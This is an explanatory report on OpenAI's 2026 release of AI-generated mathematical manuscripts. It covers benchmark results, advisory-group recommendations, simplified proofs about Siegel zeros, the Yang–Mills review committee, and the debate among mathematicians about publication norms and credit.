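An independent test in October measured the same weaknesses in other AI systems. In this test, the third round of First Proof, the systems solved ten problems but struggled with explanations and references. The first two rounds had taken place earlier in the year. Radar Digital's *Harvard debates mathematical proofs produced by AI* (2026) connected the test with a debate at Harvard. Tang and Zhao (2026) reported in *Harvard Mathematicians Divided Over AI’s Role in Research and Teaching* that some mathematicians there were concerned that AI-generated proofs can lack proper citations and thorough explanations.

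The ten problems came from mathematicians who had solved them in at most 12 pages and kept the solutions private. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), each of the five AI systems got one attempt per problem, with no human help. About 30 specialists then graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. They scored each solution separately for correctness, exposition (how clearly it is written) and attribution (whether it credits the work it relies on). A wrong answer could earn a negative score, so a system could do better by leaving a problem blank. Anthropic's system, Siege, left some problems blank.

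No single system solved every problem, though Radar Digital's summary could give that impression. First Proof (2026) reports that each problem was solved by at least one system, and that the best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine. ProofCouncil, a program built by an academic team, calls several companies' models many times and has them check the work. Astra solved seven problems without such a program.

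| | GPT-6 Astra alone | ProofCouncil |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Solutions with adequate citations | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Cost of the whole test | $36 | $1,888 |

At least three of Astra's correct solutions therefore lacked adequate citations. Even ProofCouncil's exposition was weak, and referees gave about a third of its solutions a negative average score for exposition. Only one of its ten solutions was wrong, so at least two correct ones must have been badly explained. The only system built on an open-weight model, Kimi K3, made major errors in every solution it submitted.

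First Proof didn't test the internal model behind OpenAI's release, and that model may write better or worse than Astra. But a manuscript of 60 or 200 pages is harder to organise than a 12-page proof, so the same problems are likely to appear in OpenAI's manuscripts. ProofCouncil's results suggest that more computing can improve the citations, although ProofCouncil cost 52 times as much as Astra alone.

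### Rewriting and discussing the manuscripts

Mathematicians began explaining the results to each other almost at once. The number theorist Frank Calegari posted a digest of some of them on his blog two days after the release. Colleagues can learn from a digest which results matter and roughly where the ideas come from, but it can't replace a readable proof.

The community collection of rewritten manuscripts, which Nellore and colleagues announced on 24 October, is meant to provide those. People can browse the new versions on its website, and the organisers asked for volunteer reviewers for each field in OpenAI's catalogue. One of the organisers, Rachel Ward, also helps run First Proof, and another, Johannes Schmitt, belongs to the ProofCouncil team.

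In November, seven mathematicians founded MathHelm (2026), a forum for discussing AI-generated papers. The professional mathematician who wrote its introductory post found the collection intimidating, couldn't quickly assess most of the arguments, hesitated to speak before feeling confident, and sometimes didn't know whom to ask. Useful comments had already appeared online but were scattered.

On MathHelm, researchers register under their real names and can comment on a single step, ask a question, point to a missing reference or upload their own notes without having to judge the whole paper. This suits manuscripts that combine several fields, because one person may be able to judge only a few pages. The forum forbids organisations from training AI models on its content. It is a nonprofit, separate from the workshops and conferences that OpenAI promised to fund.

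Such work takes months, and mathematicians have usually built careers on new theorems instead. In September, Sanderson (2026) proposed in *If math is more than proof* that new and compelling "motivated explanations" should earn academic credit similar to what people have received for solving open problems.

### The nine-page proof about Siegel zeros

OpenAI's 7/8 theorem rules out Siegel zeros, but its proof is 199 pages long. A separate nine-page manuscript on Siegel zeros in the release proves a weaker result, that real zeros stay at least a small distance from 1, and this distance shrinks as the modulus grows. Mathematicians didn't need this manuscript to know that there are no Siegel zeros, but they studied it because the argument was short enough to understand.

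*On the OpenAI proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist* (Banks, 2026) explains how the proof works. Each relevant L-function assigns a sign, +1 or −1, to every prime except the few that divide the modulus. A real zero extremely close to 1 would force almost all primes up to a large power of the modulus to have the sign −1. Number theorists already knew this, and the rest of the proof shows that the signs can't follow this pattern.

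The model turned the signs into statements about divisibility. It used numbers built from whole numbers, √2 and √d, where d depends on the modulus. If a prime p has the sign −1, raising such a number to the power p gives the same result as changing the sign of √d (and sometimes of √2), plus a multiple of p. For example, when d = 5 and p = 3, (1 + √5)³ = 16 + 8√5, which is 1 − √5 plus 15 + 9√5, a multiple of 3.

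The model put powers of many such numbers into a huge square table and calculated its determinant, a standard way of combining a table's entries into one number. This leads to a nonzero whole number. The size of the entries limits how large that number can be, but it must also be divisible by high powers of all the primes with the sign −1. If nearly all primes have that sign, the two requirements conflict. In Banks's version, the logarithm of the largest possible value is only about 13/16 of the logarithm of the smallest value that divisibility allows.

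Banks studied the manuscript himself, then produced a report on it and an expanded draft of the proof with Claude's help. He went through that draft line by line, rewriting proofs and changing the notation, and he takes responsibility for every line of the final 19-page version. OpenAI's proof is by contradiction and uses an infinite sequence of functions, so it gives no numerical values. Banks made the argument direct and found that an L-function with modulus q has no real zero above 1 − 0.003/log q. For a modulus of 10¹⁰⁰, that bound is about 0.999987.

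Bryce Kerr read a draft of Banks's account and found a simpler argument with help from ChatGPT. *A simpler proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros* (Kerr, 2026) replaces the determinant with the pigeonhole principle, which is also why two people in a group of 367 must share a birthday. Kerr evaluates each polynomial in a large collection at the same N⁴ points and lists the remainders when the values are divided by a huge number P. There are more polynomials than possible lists, so two polynomials have the same list.

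Their difference is then a multiple of P at every point. It is also too small to be a nonzero multiple of P, so it is zero at all N⁴ points. But David Masser proved in 1981 that a polynomial needs a high degree to vanish at so many points of this kind, and Kerr's polynomial has at most half that degree. This contradiction completes the proof. Kerr's version gives no numerical constant, so Banks's is still useful to someone who needs one.

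Terence Tao posted his own sketch of the proof on 19 October. The next day, in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) invited people to use AI to explore these arguments in a way that adds to human understanding. He chose a related problem about factorization in number systems. Among numbers of the form a + b√−5, for example, 6 factors both as 2 × 3 and as (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Only nine of the systems built from the square root of a negative number avoid this kind of double factorization. For decades mathematicians could show only that there was at most one more, and a tenth would have been closely tied to a Siegel zero. They had ruled it out by the 1960s, so participants can compare their findings with a known answer.

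More papers on Landau–Siegel zeros appeared that month. *An explicit elementary proof of no Landau–Siegel zeros* (2026) cites Banks, Kerr, Tao's sketch, preprints by Green and van Dijk, and a version that GPT-6 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote. *Landau-Siegel zeros over a base field and effective Brauer-Siegel* (2026) studies the question in other number systems and connects it with the Brauer–Siegel theorem, an estimate related to how badly unique factorization fails.

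### What other papers took from the release

Baiying Liu's *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, dated four days after the release, adjusts the parameters of the method used to prove the 7/8 theorem. The proof works at a scale Z and uses extra prime factors of combined size Z^ℓ, which gives a limit on the zeros of 11/12 − ℓ/4. With no extra primes, ℓ is 0 and the limit is 11/12, the first one the model reached. OpenAI used ℓ = 1/6, which gives 7/8.

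Liu raised ℓ to about 0.16684, which lowers the limit from 0.875 to 0.874957. Liu also showed that no other settings do better with the same estimates, so getting a much lower limit from this method requires improving one of the estimates.

Liu's result has a Lean proof that also covers the Hecke L-functions of the Eisenstein integers. Liu cites a note in OpenAI's repository that lists these functions as part of OpenAI's formalization too, which removes some of the earlier doubt about them. The November theorem has since surpassed both limits for zeta and Dirichlet L-functions.

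An AI tool helped Liu draft the paper and search for better limits, and Claude helped audit it. A follow-up paper written this way doesn't by itself show how much a person understood. Extending an argument to a new setting is somewhat better evidence of understanding. Cureton and Thorner did this when they extended the 7/8 method to every number field, but they also had an AI program generate and verify their proof. Banks's line-by-line account is stronger evidence than either.

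Some papers use only the statement of a theorem, not its proof. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) cites OpenAI's Unique Games manuscript. The paper is about dividing networks in which no point has more than a fixed number of links. It probably uses the manuscript's theorem to show that improving on its own algorithms is NP-hard, which would previously have depended on a conjecture. Mathematicians could do that without understanding the strange code inside the theorem's proof.

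Someone has to take the proofs apart to find ideas that work elsewhere. Xie collected what he calls "instruments" from the release, which include new objects, inequalities and ways of organising a proof, as well as old tools used in new settings. He also recorded closely related earlier work that the manuscripts don't cite, which helps readers find a clearer account of an idea. Some of these instruments could still be useful even if the proof around them fails, because a lemma can be correct in a paper whose main theorem is wrong. Xie plans to present their applications in a separate paper.

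## Did OpenAI publish the results in the way mathematicians had asked?

OpenAI did so only in part. On 29 September 2026, a week before the release, the independent Advisory Group asked AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other people can't use. It also explained how companies that continued should publish their results. OpenAI continued the testing. It followed the advice on keeping old versions and partly followed the advice on Lean proofs, but it hosted the files itself and published prompts for only ten results. Three weeks later, it gave its next major results to outside experts before posting them.

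### The Advisory Group

OpenAI announced the group on 21 September in a post titled *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The company wrote that its new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but gave no details of the results. It said it had been discussing how best to inform mathematicians. OpenAI had begun training the model on 28 August.

By then OpenAI was under pressure from mathematicians, who had published a statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, earlier that month after the Navier–Stokes dispute. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI створює консультативну групу з математики* that the signatories included 25 Fields Medallists. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the statement by 22 September, and that the group grew out of OpenAI's response to it.

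According to the home page of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), OpenAI first approached a few mathematicians about an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, they instead set up AGMAI as an independent group and invited others to join. Its nine members are François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. Some already knew AI mathematics well. Gowers had assessed the unit-distance result in May, and Hairer and Srivastava helped organise the First Proof tests.

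The members are unpaid, and the Institute for Advanced Study provides legal, technical and communications support. Hairer says they have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements, so OpenAI has little control over what the group says. The group has no power over OpenAI's decisions, and Сизов reports that OpenAI ruled out from the start any advice from the group on how fast to advance its own mathematics.

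Hairer acknowledged that nine people can't represent all mathematicians and that the companies can ignore them, and he expected the companies to use whatever the group said for publicity. He joined partly because he had criticised the "abject levels of scholarship" in earlier releases, and thought he could hardly refuse when asked how to do better. One reader, Jerome Buzzi, replied that the companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians if they cared about academic standards. That is a fair point about citations and exposition, but an employee would have found it much harder to ask OpenAI publicly to stop.

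### What the group asked for, and what OpenAI did

AGMAI asked mathematicians how a company should release such results and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) says that "a clear plurality" of the replies supported its recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, and people with strong views were probably more likely to reply.

If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated proof and takes responsibility for it, the group wants the usual procedure of a preprint, peer review and talks. Its other recommendations are for proofs that nobody yet understands, which make up most of OpenAI's release.

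| What the group recommended | What OpenAI did on 6 October | Did it follow the advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Published results from about 4,000 attempts by an unreleased model, and defended such testing | No |
| Search the literature and cite the papers that first introduced each idea | Included bibliographies, and promised better citations in later releases | Partly |
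| Have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional, readable paper | Published write-ups of very uneven quality, and promised better exposition later | Partly |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of changes | Used its own GitHub repository, kept every earlier version and gave each paper a citation block | Partly |
| For each result, publish the model's name, prompts, summarized reasoning, time and cost | Published prompts and summaries for ten results and an average for computing, but no model name | Mostly not |
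| Formalize proofs as far as possible and state what is missing | Supplied complete Lean proofs for about 42% of the families by 10 October | Partly |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how people chose the problems | Gave the number of attempts, but not how it chose the problems | Partly |
| Fund work on understanding, with existing nonprofits deciding who gets the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes, without amounts or a funding body | Not yet |

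The group also commented on access to powerful models. Capucci (2026), summarising the advice on Mathstodon, read it as meaning that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access. On 6 October mathematicians had the results but could not yet use the model, which OpenAI said it was working to release responsibly.

OpenAI defends private testing by saying it needs to evaluate its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop better tools for scientists. A company does need to test a model before releasing it, but it could use problems like those in First Proof, which mathematicians have solved without publishing the solutions. This would test whether the model can find new proofs, and no one else would be left with hundreds of manuscripts to read. Such problems would be less useful for finding the model's limits once it can solve nearly all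 of them.

The prompts should have been the easiest thing to get right, because OpenAI already had them and publishing the rest would have taken little work compared with writing a paper or a Lean proof. Perhaps it didn't want competitors to see how it poses problems, but it didn't say so in the announcement. A list of the failed problems would also have been useful, to show mathematicians where the model got stuck.

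Hosting matters less from day to day, because someone who cites a theorem from an early version can still find that version even if OpenAI later changes the numbering. But OpenAI controls the only official copy, so mathematicians who rely on it have to trust the company to keep it online for decades. OpenAI says it is still exploring hosts that would meet the group's guidelines.

### Credit and exposition

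The group's rule on credit requires the company to cite a paper that already contains an idea, even if the model came up with that idea by itself. People follow the same rule when they discover that somebody else had their idea first.

The October manuscripts average about 23 references each, based on DePue's totals. That average doesn't show whether they credit the right people, since a manuscript can cite 23 papers and leave out the one that contains its main idea. Xie's survey found closely related earlier work missing from some of the manuscripts.

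The group asked for friendly introductions and precise statements. It didn't want papers full of "wordy reasoning and non-standard terminology". It accepted that models might not write as well as a good human author, but expected companies to get the best writing they could from them before release.

Cost was probably not the main obstacle to rewriting the manuscripts within a week. If rewriting a manuscript takes as much computing as finding an average result, rewriting all 722 would have cost between about $70,000 and $700,000, based on Leech and colleagues' rough estimate of $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI spent several million dollars on Navier–Stokes. Checking the rewritten versions for new errors would have taken longer, and the group had also asked for results "as soon as possible".

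OpenAI came close to admitting the problem in its announcement by committing to "further improving the quality of the papers" in future releases. For this release, much of that work fell to volunteers such as Nellore and colleagues, although the group had written that companies should make these improvements themselves rather than leave them to mathematicians afterwards.

After the release, according to Constantin, the advisers called it "the beginning, not the completion", presumably of the work of understanding the results. Constantin also quotes their warning about "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". OpenAI says it drew on the group's advice, and for several rows in the table it did. But the group's opening request was that companies not do this kind of work at all, so OpenAI's use of its advice does not show that the group approved of the release.

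### Was it right to publish everything at once?

The best argument against the way OpenAI released the results is the burden on readers. First Proof needed about 30 specialists to grade answers to ten problems. At the same rate, OpenAI's 372 families would need more than 1,100 specialists, and many of the papers are much longer. The specialists would often be people whose own research the results had just overtaken. The Association for Human Mathematics objected on these grounds among others, calling the release of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" (AHM (2026)).

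OpenAI could have published ten families a week, but it would not have finished until June 2027, and mathematicians would have spent months on problems that it had already solved. They were in this position for the two weeks after 21 September, when they knew that the model had resolved more than 100 problems but not which ones. A doctoral student choosing a thesis topic would have wanted the list immediately.

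It's harder to be fair to people who were close to a solution. A mathematician might have spent three years on a conjecture and lacked only one lemma when OpenAI posted a complete proof. Under the group's rule, she would get credit for ideas she had published, but not for a draft on her computer. If OpenAI had announced the problems a month before the proofs, she could have posted what she had. But anyone else could have done the same, and the announcement might have started a race to fill the gaps with AI.

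Some people already get advance warning through rumours. The computer scientists who heard in September that OpenAI might have a Unique Games proof had time to publish their own milestone first. Someone without friends at an AI company or a leading university would probably have heard nothing. A public list of solved problems would at least give everyone the same notice.

Early access also had benefits. Liu improved the 7/8 limit within four days, and Banks and Kerr produced clearer proofs about Siegel zeros within weeks. They could do this because OpenAI had posted whole arguments, not just the theorems. On balance, releasing the statements and any existing proofs quickly seems right. Most of the avoidable burden came from how OpenAI wrote the papers, which a slower schedule alone wouldn't have fixed.

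### Giving the Yang–Mills proof to physicists first

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results and tried a different procedure, giving each one to a team of outside experts, whom it called shepherds. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) lists their tasks: to understand the proof, verify it, write an explanation that people can follow, check the credit given to earlier work and decide how to make the material public. Ryan Williams's team received the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis.

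Another of the three was about quantum Yang–Mills theory. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down this type of theory in 1954, according to *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), an explainer on the physics blog 4 gravitons. Physicists now use it to describe the force that holds atomic nuclei together. In electromagnetism, light carries the force between charges but has no charge itself. In Yang–Mills theory, the carriers of the force also act on each other, which makes the equations much harder.

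To calculate with the theory, physicists can replace continuous space and time with a grid of points. They make the spacing smaller and adjust the theory's constants so that the predictions approach fixed values. This works very well in practice, but nobody had proved that it leads to a well-defined theory in four dimensions (three of space and one of time) as the spacing shrinks to zero. Mathematicians call this the question of whether the theory "exists".

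The Millennium Prize problem requires a proof that the theory exists and that it has a mass gap, which means that every particle in the theory has at least some fixed amount of energy. The issue goes back to 1954. According to DoNews, Yang recalled that the theory seemed to predict charged particles without mass, which don't exist in nature, and that he and Mills published it anyway because it was beautiful. OpenAI claimed existence but not the mass gap, so its result doesn't win the prize. It also claimed existence for theories that include matter, including one that contains the Standard Model of particle physics.

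The five people who received the proof were Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Gross chairs the committee and shared a Nobel Prize for work on this theory. He is at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics, which hosts the *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*. Jaffe and Witten, a member of the Advisory Group, wrote the official description of the prize problem.

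On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that they were comparing the definitions in the Lean proof with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They hoped to release the proof the following week and promised a full day's notice. Outsiders were getting impatient, and on 12 November Antipov reported in *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик* (2026) that nobody could fully make sense of the proof.

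In their fourth statement, on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported two problems with OpenAI's first submission, including a formal theorem that was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. We can therefore say that the model proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, the version without matter.

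The other problem, the committee found, was that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on. OpenAI had announced this result less than three weeks after promising better citations.

Both findings support checking before release. But the committee's decision to withhold the material was quite controversial, and its members accept that both sides have good arguments. Outside experts might have spotted the weak theorem just as quickly if they had been able to read it. Someone found the sign error in the October manuscripts within a day of their release. While the committee withheld the proof, others working on Yang–Mills theory couldn't build on it or compare it with their own attempts.

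The Advisory Group's principles don't settle this dispute. The group wanted companies to release results as soon as possible, but it also wanted mathematicians, not companies, to lead the work of understanding them. OpenAI gave scientists control of the Yang–Mills proof, and they chose to wait.

Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is sensible, and compare it with the few days that the preprint server arXiv holds papers for moderation. But they think a committee shouldn't set the rules it applies. They want physicists to decide on a policy openly, preferably through a professional society. Until that happens, they won't delay any releases.

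On 25 November they therefore released all the remaining OpenAI material they had in a GitHub repository under their group's name. It contains both Lean and informal proofs. They marked each newly released item as unassessed and listed the problems they already knew of. Their assessments are still to come, so the claims about theories with matter need more checking. Other researchers have sent the committee their own work on four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory and remain free to publish it at any time.

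## How did mathematicians react, at Harvard and elsewhere?

The results astonished many mathematicians, but they disagreed about whether the release was good for their subject. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI, while Scott Aaronson replied that open problems are there for anyone to solve. Student reporters at Harvard also found mathematicians divided, although OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result from September prompted their article. Nobody has reliably measured how common each view is among mathematicians.

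### More than 100 signed reactions

The hosts of the blog Proofs and Prompts posted their collection of reactions on 8 October, two days after the release. They added more the next day and kept it open for another week. They wanted "a snapshot of the community's gut feeling", and listed contributors by name, without university or career stage, to show that everyone was in the same position.

The contributors to the collection chose to write in, didn't answer the same questions, and probably read the blog already, so readers could learn little about mathematicians in general from even a careful count of their views. Losing a research problem is much worse for a student three years into a thesis on it than for a professor with a permanent job, but the collection leaves out career stages, so readers can't tell which of them is writing.

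Mark Hagen of the University of Bristol thought the same information was missing. In *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (2026), he asked people about their place in the research community and the economy as well as their opinions. He checks who they are and posts their answers word for word, with or without their names. He says it isn't a rigorous survey either. One commenter asked for anonymous multiple-choice questions instead, to find out "what people actually think, beyond the few who are vocal about their opinions". Hagen replied that, as far as he knew, other people were planning such a survey with social scientists.

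Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran an anonymous survey of graduate students and postdocs. They point out in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026) that most public comments had come from Fields Medallists, AI companies and established professors, although early-career researchers have the most at stake.

### Open problems as a shared resource

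Henry Wilton wrote in Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians had built up their open problems over decades or even centuries, and that the problems are valuable because mathematicians made them so. Open problems give a field its structure, its long-term goals and a way to measure progress. For 80 years, for example, people could test a new idea about graph colouring by asking whether it settled another case of Hadwiger's conjecture. Now that the conjecture is known to be false, they need a different test.

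This explains how a correct solution can still be a loss. But mathematicians don't usually mourn a conjecture when a colleague proves it. They gave Hong Wang a Fields Medal for her work on the Kakeya problem. When a person solves a problem, the field gains someone who understands the solution and can suggest what to try next. OpenAI's release removed hundreds of problems at once without providing anyone like that. So how much mathematicians have lost depends largely on whether they can learn to understand the proofs.

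In *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford argues that mathematicians should preserve people's ability to understand and explore the subject, but shouldn't keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. For him, the goal is more public knowledge and understanding, whether the discoveries come from people, AI or both. He admits that he fears for his own job, but he thinks many recent statements confuse this fear with the question of what mathematical research is for.

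### Complaints about OpenAI's conduct

Wilton also accused OpenAI of damaging the norms of mathematics. He objected that it didn't name any authors, didn't submit the papers to journals, and didn't say how it chose the problems or how often the model failed.

The complaint about authors is only partly fair. If a model wrote the papers, listing employees as authors would credit them with work they hadn't done. OpenAI could still have named someone to answer questions about each paper, which would help readers who find a gap in a proof.

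Submitting all 722 papers to journals would also have caused problems, because editors would have had to find referees for them, and many are long. OpenAI could have submitted a few of the most important ones.

Wilton is right that OpenAI didn't explain how it chose the problems. It gave the total number of attempts but didn't list the failures, so nobody can work out the failure rate for any particular field, including Wilton's own, group theory.

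His last complaint is about money, and better citations or perfect proofs wouldn't resolve it. Mathematicians made their papers free to read, and in his view OpenAI's models learned to reason by copying the reasoning in them. OpenAI now has a valuable product, and the mathematicians got nothing for their papers.

### What is left for mathematicians to do?

Tim Santens had considered the theorem about the zeta function "complete science fiction". He concluded that research mathematics will have to change enormously, whatever people think of how the AI companies behave.

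Nicholas Williams pointed out that mathematicians have to work out what the good conjectures are, as well as solve problems. He still felt that an era was ending, because the ability to solve problems had been a distinguishing feature of mathematicians. He found this sad for people who enjoy problem-solving.

Roman Sauer, who had found his own technique in two of the solutions, warned mathematicians against retreating to whatever currently looks like a human strength. Posing good conjectures could be one such strength. Sauer thinks this retreat would steadily shrink mathematicians' role, and that they should take a much broader view of their work.

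Henry Bradford worried most that bright young people might no longer have a reason to put in the years of effort it takes to become good enough to contribute to mathematics.

Others had lost a problem or a whole field they had worked on for years. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a French Fields Medallist, said on the radio the next day that he had cried so much he woke his daughter. According to Gastineau (2026), in *Maths et IA*, Duminil-Copin said OpenAI had "annihilated" his field. Dana Moshkovitz's nine-year-old son teased her that a robot had solved the problem she had worked on for her whole career. Her husband, Aaronson, writes that she could at least feel vindicated, because she had never doubted the Unique Games Conjecture, while many of her colleagues had.

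Omer Reingold joked that he had said nothing when AI came for Navier–Stokes, because he never worked on it, but realised that things were serious when it came for the question about random bits and memory, which he had spent years on. Early reactions like his should be treated with caution, since people's views can depend on whether the manuscripts cover their own field.

The speed surprised even people who had expected this to happen. Xiaolei Wu had thought such a day would come about a year later than it did. In September, Richard Schwartz of Brown University had published a gloomy short story set in June 2035, in which an AI proves the Riemann hypothesis and one of the last mathematicians in his department goes home disheartened. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis about two months after the story was published.

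### What AHM argues and asks for

AHM's founders announced it on 12 September, before the release, as an organisation run jointly by mathematicians at all career stages. They said its main goal was to protect mathematics "from the jaws of AI companies" (Association for Human Mathematics (2026)). It has working groups on teaching, hiring and journal policies.

AHM published its statement on the release on 7 October. Terence Tao reposted it on his blog as a guest post, which doesn't mean that he agrees with it. The statement makes four main points:

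- Mathematicians did not ask for this work.
- OpenAI ignored the Advisory Group's opening request, that companies not test advanced problems on internal models, while using the group to make the release look legitimate.
- The release doesn't advance mathematics, because mathematicians have their own view of what progress is, and human understanding is central to it.
- Publishing more than 700 files at once shows power, not scholarship.

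AHM asks mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, and asks them and the public to be sceptical of this way of publishing. It does not ask for a law or a ban.

It's unclear how many people support the statement, because AHM's communications working group signed it and there is no list of individual signatures. The association has 808 members, according to its *Members* page, but joining doesn't mean endorsing the statement. By comparison, the Fields Medallists' declaration in September had more than 7,000 signatures within a week.

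To join AHM, people must publicly promise not to give AI companies labour, mathematical knowledge, advice or publicity, and not to publish mathematical texts that AI models generated. About two thirds of the 808 members (532) have also promised not to use AI in their research at all.

### Are AHM's arguments convincing?

The first point is weak because mathematicians who publish a conjecture invite everyone to try it, and Erdős even offered money for solutions. The point is stronger if AHM means, as Wilton does, that nobody asked for hundreds of problems to disappear in one day.

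AHM is right that OpenAI did what the Advisory Group had asked companies not to do. But AHM's statement goes too far in accusing OpenAI of "total disregard for the norms of scientific research". OpenAI kept old versions of the papers, withdrew faulty papers within a day and supplied Lean proofs for many of the results.

The third point depends on what counts as progress. If only human understanding counts, a Lean proof that nobody can follow adds nothing by itself. AHM applied the same standard to the Riemann hypothesis announcement in November. Gastineau quotes AHM as saying that the announcement relied on more than a century of human work but didn't advance mathematical understanding by a single day.

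Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, had answered this kind of objection before the release. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding changes over time. Mathematicians came to accept symbolic calculation and then computer-assisted proofs, and they accept the classification of finite simple groups even though it is too long for any one person to absorb fully. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in the same way.

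Nguyen works for an AI company. In his best example, the classification, no single person understood all of it, but each part had authors who understood it and could answer questions. Mathematicians have to work through most of OpenAI's manuscripts without that help.

However, Banks and Kerr understood the short proof about Siegel zeros well enough to simplify it within weeks. They couldn't have done that without the release, so the release has advanced the subject in at least one case, even by AHM's standard. AHM's view of the many manuscripts that nobody had yet understood was reasonable in October, but it could prove wrong as people read them.

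The boycott probably wouldn't stop OpenAI from producing more proofs, because the company says almost all of the released proofs came from a single agent and a single prompt. OpenAI needs outside mathematicians more for checking proofs, tracing ideas to earlier papers and writing explanations. Those parts of future releases could get worse if the best mathematicians refuse to help. Mathematicians could still study the published files on their own, as many already do.

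A boycott would also deny OpenAI the use of respected names. In late September, François Charles, director of the mathematics department at the École normale supérieure in Paris, told journalists about the Advisory Group at a press breakfast. Gastineau describes the mood there as optimistic. About a week later, OpenAI published its results anyway and said it had benefited from the group's advice. Hairer and the other members can criticise OpenAI in public, but they can't stop the company from mentioning them. Some French mathematicians are now angry with colleagues who cooperate with the companies.

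### Aaronson's reply

On 9 October Aaronson updated his blog post about the release with a reply to AHM. He wrote that many people on social media had mocked the line "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." He imagined G. H. Hardy saying something similar to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician who sent Hardy pages of strange formulas in 1913.

The comparison with Ramanujan fits in some ways. He gave few proofs, and it took other mathematicians decades to work out why many of his formulas are true. Nobody had asked for the formulas, and they turned out to be extremely valuable. But Hardy could invite Ramanujan to Cambridge and question him, while in October mathematicians outside OpenAI couldn't question the model that had written the manuscripts.

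Aaronson mainly argued against the position that nobody should spoil mathematicians' fun by using AI on their open problems. He objected that it violates the principle that anyone may try to solve a mathematical problem, "even a hated corporation", and that its supporters haven't shown that holding back would benefit the public rather than mathematicians' careers. He also argued that nobody could enforce it once anyone with a ChatGPT or Claude subscription has a model that can solve such problems.

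The principle that anyone may try an open problem is hard to reject. If companies were barred, someone would have to decide who may try, and many amateurs and outsiders have solved problems that professionals could not. But you can accept the principle and still object to how OpenAI wrote the papers and credited earlier work, or to its decision to publish everything at once.

The second objection is a fair response to the October statement, in which the Association for Human Mathematics says that scientific norms keep mathematics in the public interest but doesn't explain how. The association makes a better case on its home page, where it argues that progress needs human expertise, that people build this expertise by writing and thinking carefully, and that automation takes away students' opportunities to do so. If far fewer people learn to do research, fewer will be able to tell whether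 an AI has proved the right theorem, and that would matter to the public. But this is more a reason to change how universities train people than to leave problems unsolved.

Aaronson accepts part of this. He gives the practical uses he hopes for as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of the field, but says this won't convince anyone who is happy to leave both the understanding and the applications to AI.

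Good evidence supports the third objection over the long run. Alpöge solved half of OpenAI's August problems within a day using a different company's model, and by November that company's AI had settled the Riemann hypothesis. If OpenAI had held back, others would probably have solved many of the same problems soon afterwards. A short delay would be more practical, because only a few companies have the strongest unreleased models, and they could agree to wait. It would help only people who could use a few more months, such as students about to finish a thesis.

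AHM didn't ask for a ban, so this objection doesn't apply to its request. Mathematicians can refuse to work with OpenAI without any enforcement.

Despite the mockery, the two sides also share some concerns about AI companies. Aaronson wants mathematicians and computer scientists to hold the companies accountable for their conduct in these fields, but he considers it much more important to press them on the pace of AI progress and on preventing a catastrophe for civilisation. AHM also objects to the companies' effects on society and the environment. Aaronson and AHM disagree mostly about whether mathematicians should cooperate with the companies while putting pressure on them.

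### Harvard

Tang and Zhao interviewed a dozen Harvard mathematicians, including professors, researchers and lecturers, for *The Harvard Crimson*, the student newspaper. Their article appeared on 21 October, two weeks after the release, but it is about the September result on Navier–Stokes and doesn't mention the October manuscripts. Its quotations are therefore evidence of what people at Harvard think about AI in mathematics, not of what they think about the October release.

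The clearest disagreement was between Melanie Matchett Wood and Ahsan Khan. Wood, a professor and a member of the Advisory Group, wants people to use AI to increase human understanding, and doesn't want knowledge stored only in machines. Khan, a research associate, cares more about whether a result is accurate than about where it came from. He said the equations of general relativity would be the same whether they came from Einstein, Hilbert or ChatGPT.

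Khan's example works best for results that people can use without knowing where they came from. A physicist can calculate an orbit from the equations and compare it with observations, and a computer scientist can use the Unique Games theorem without reading its proof. The example works less well for a conjecture that almost everyone already believed, because learning that it is true changes little, and mathematicians hoped to learn much more from seeing why it is true.

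Lorenzo Riva, a lecturer, has avoided AI in his research largely because he worries that a model might plagiarise his work. He thinks authors should decide whether companies can train models on their papers. Riva's concern, which is similar to Tristan Buckmaster's in September, would remain even if AI wrote perfectly clear proofs.

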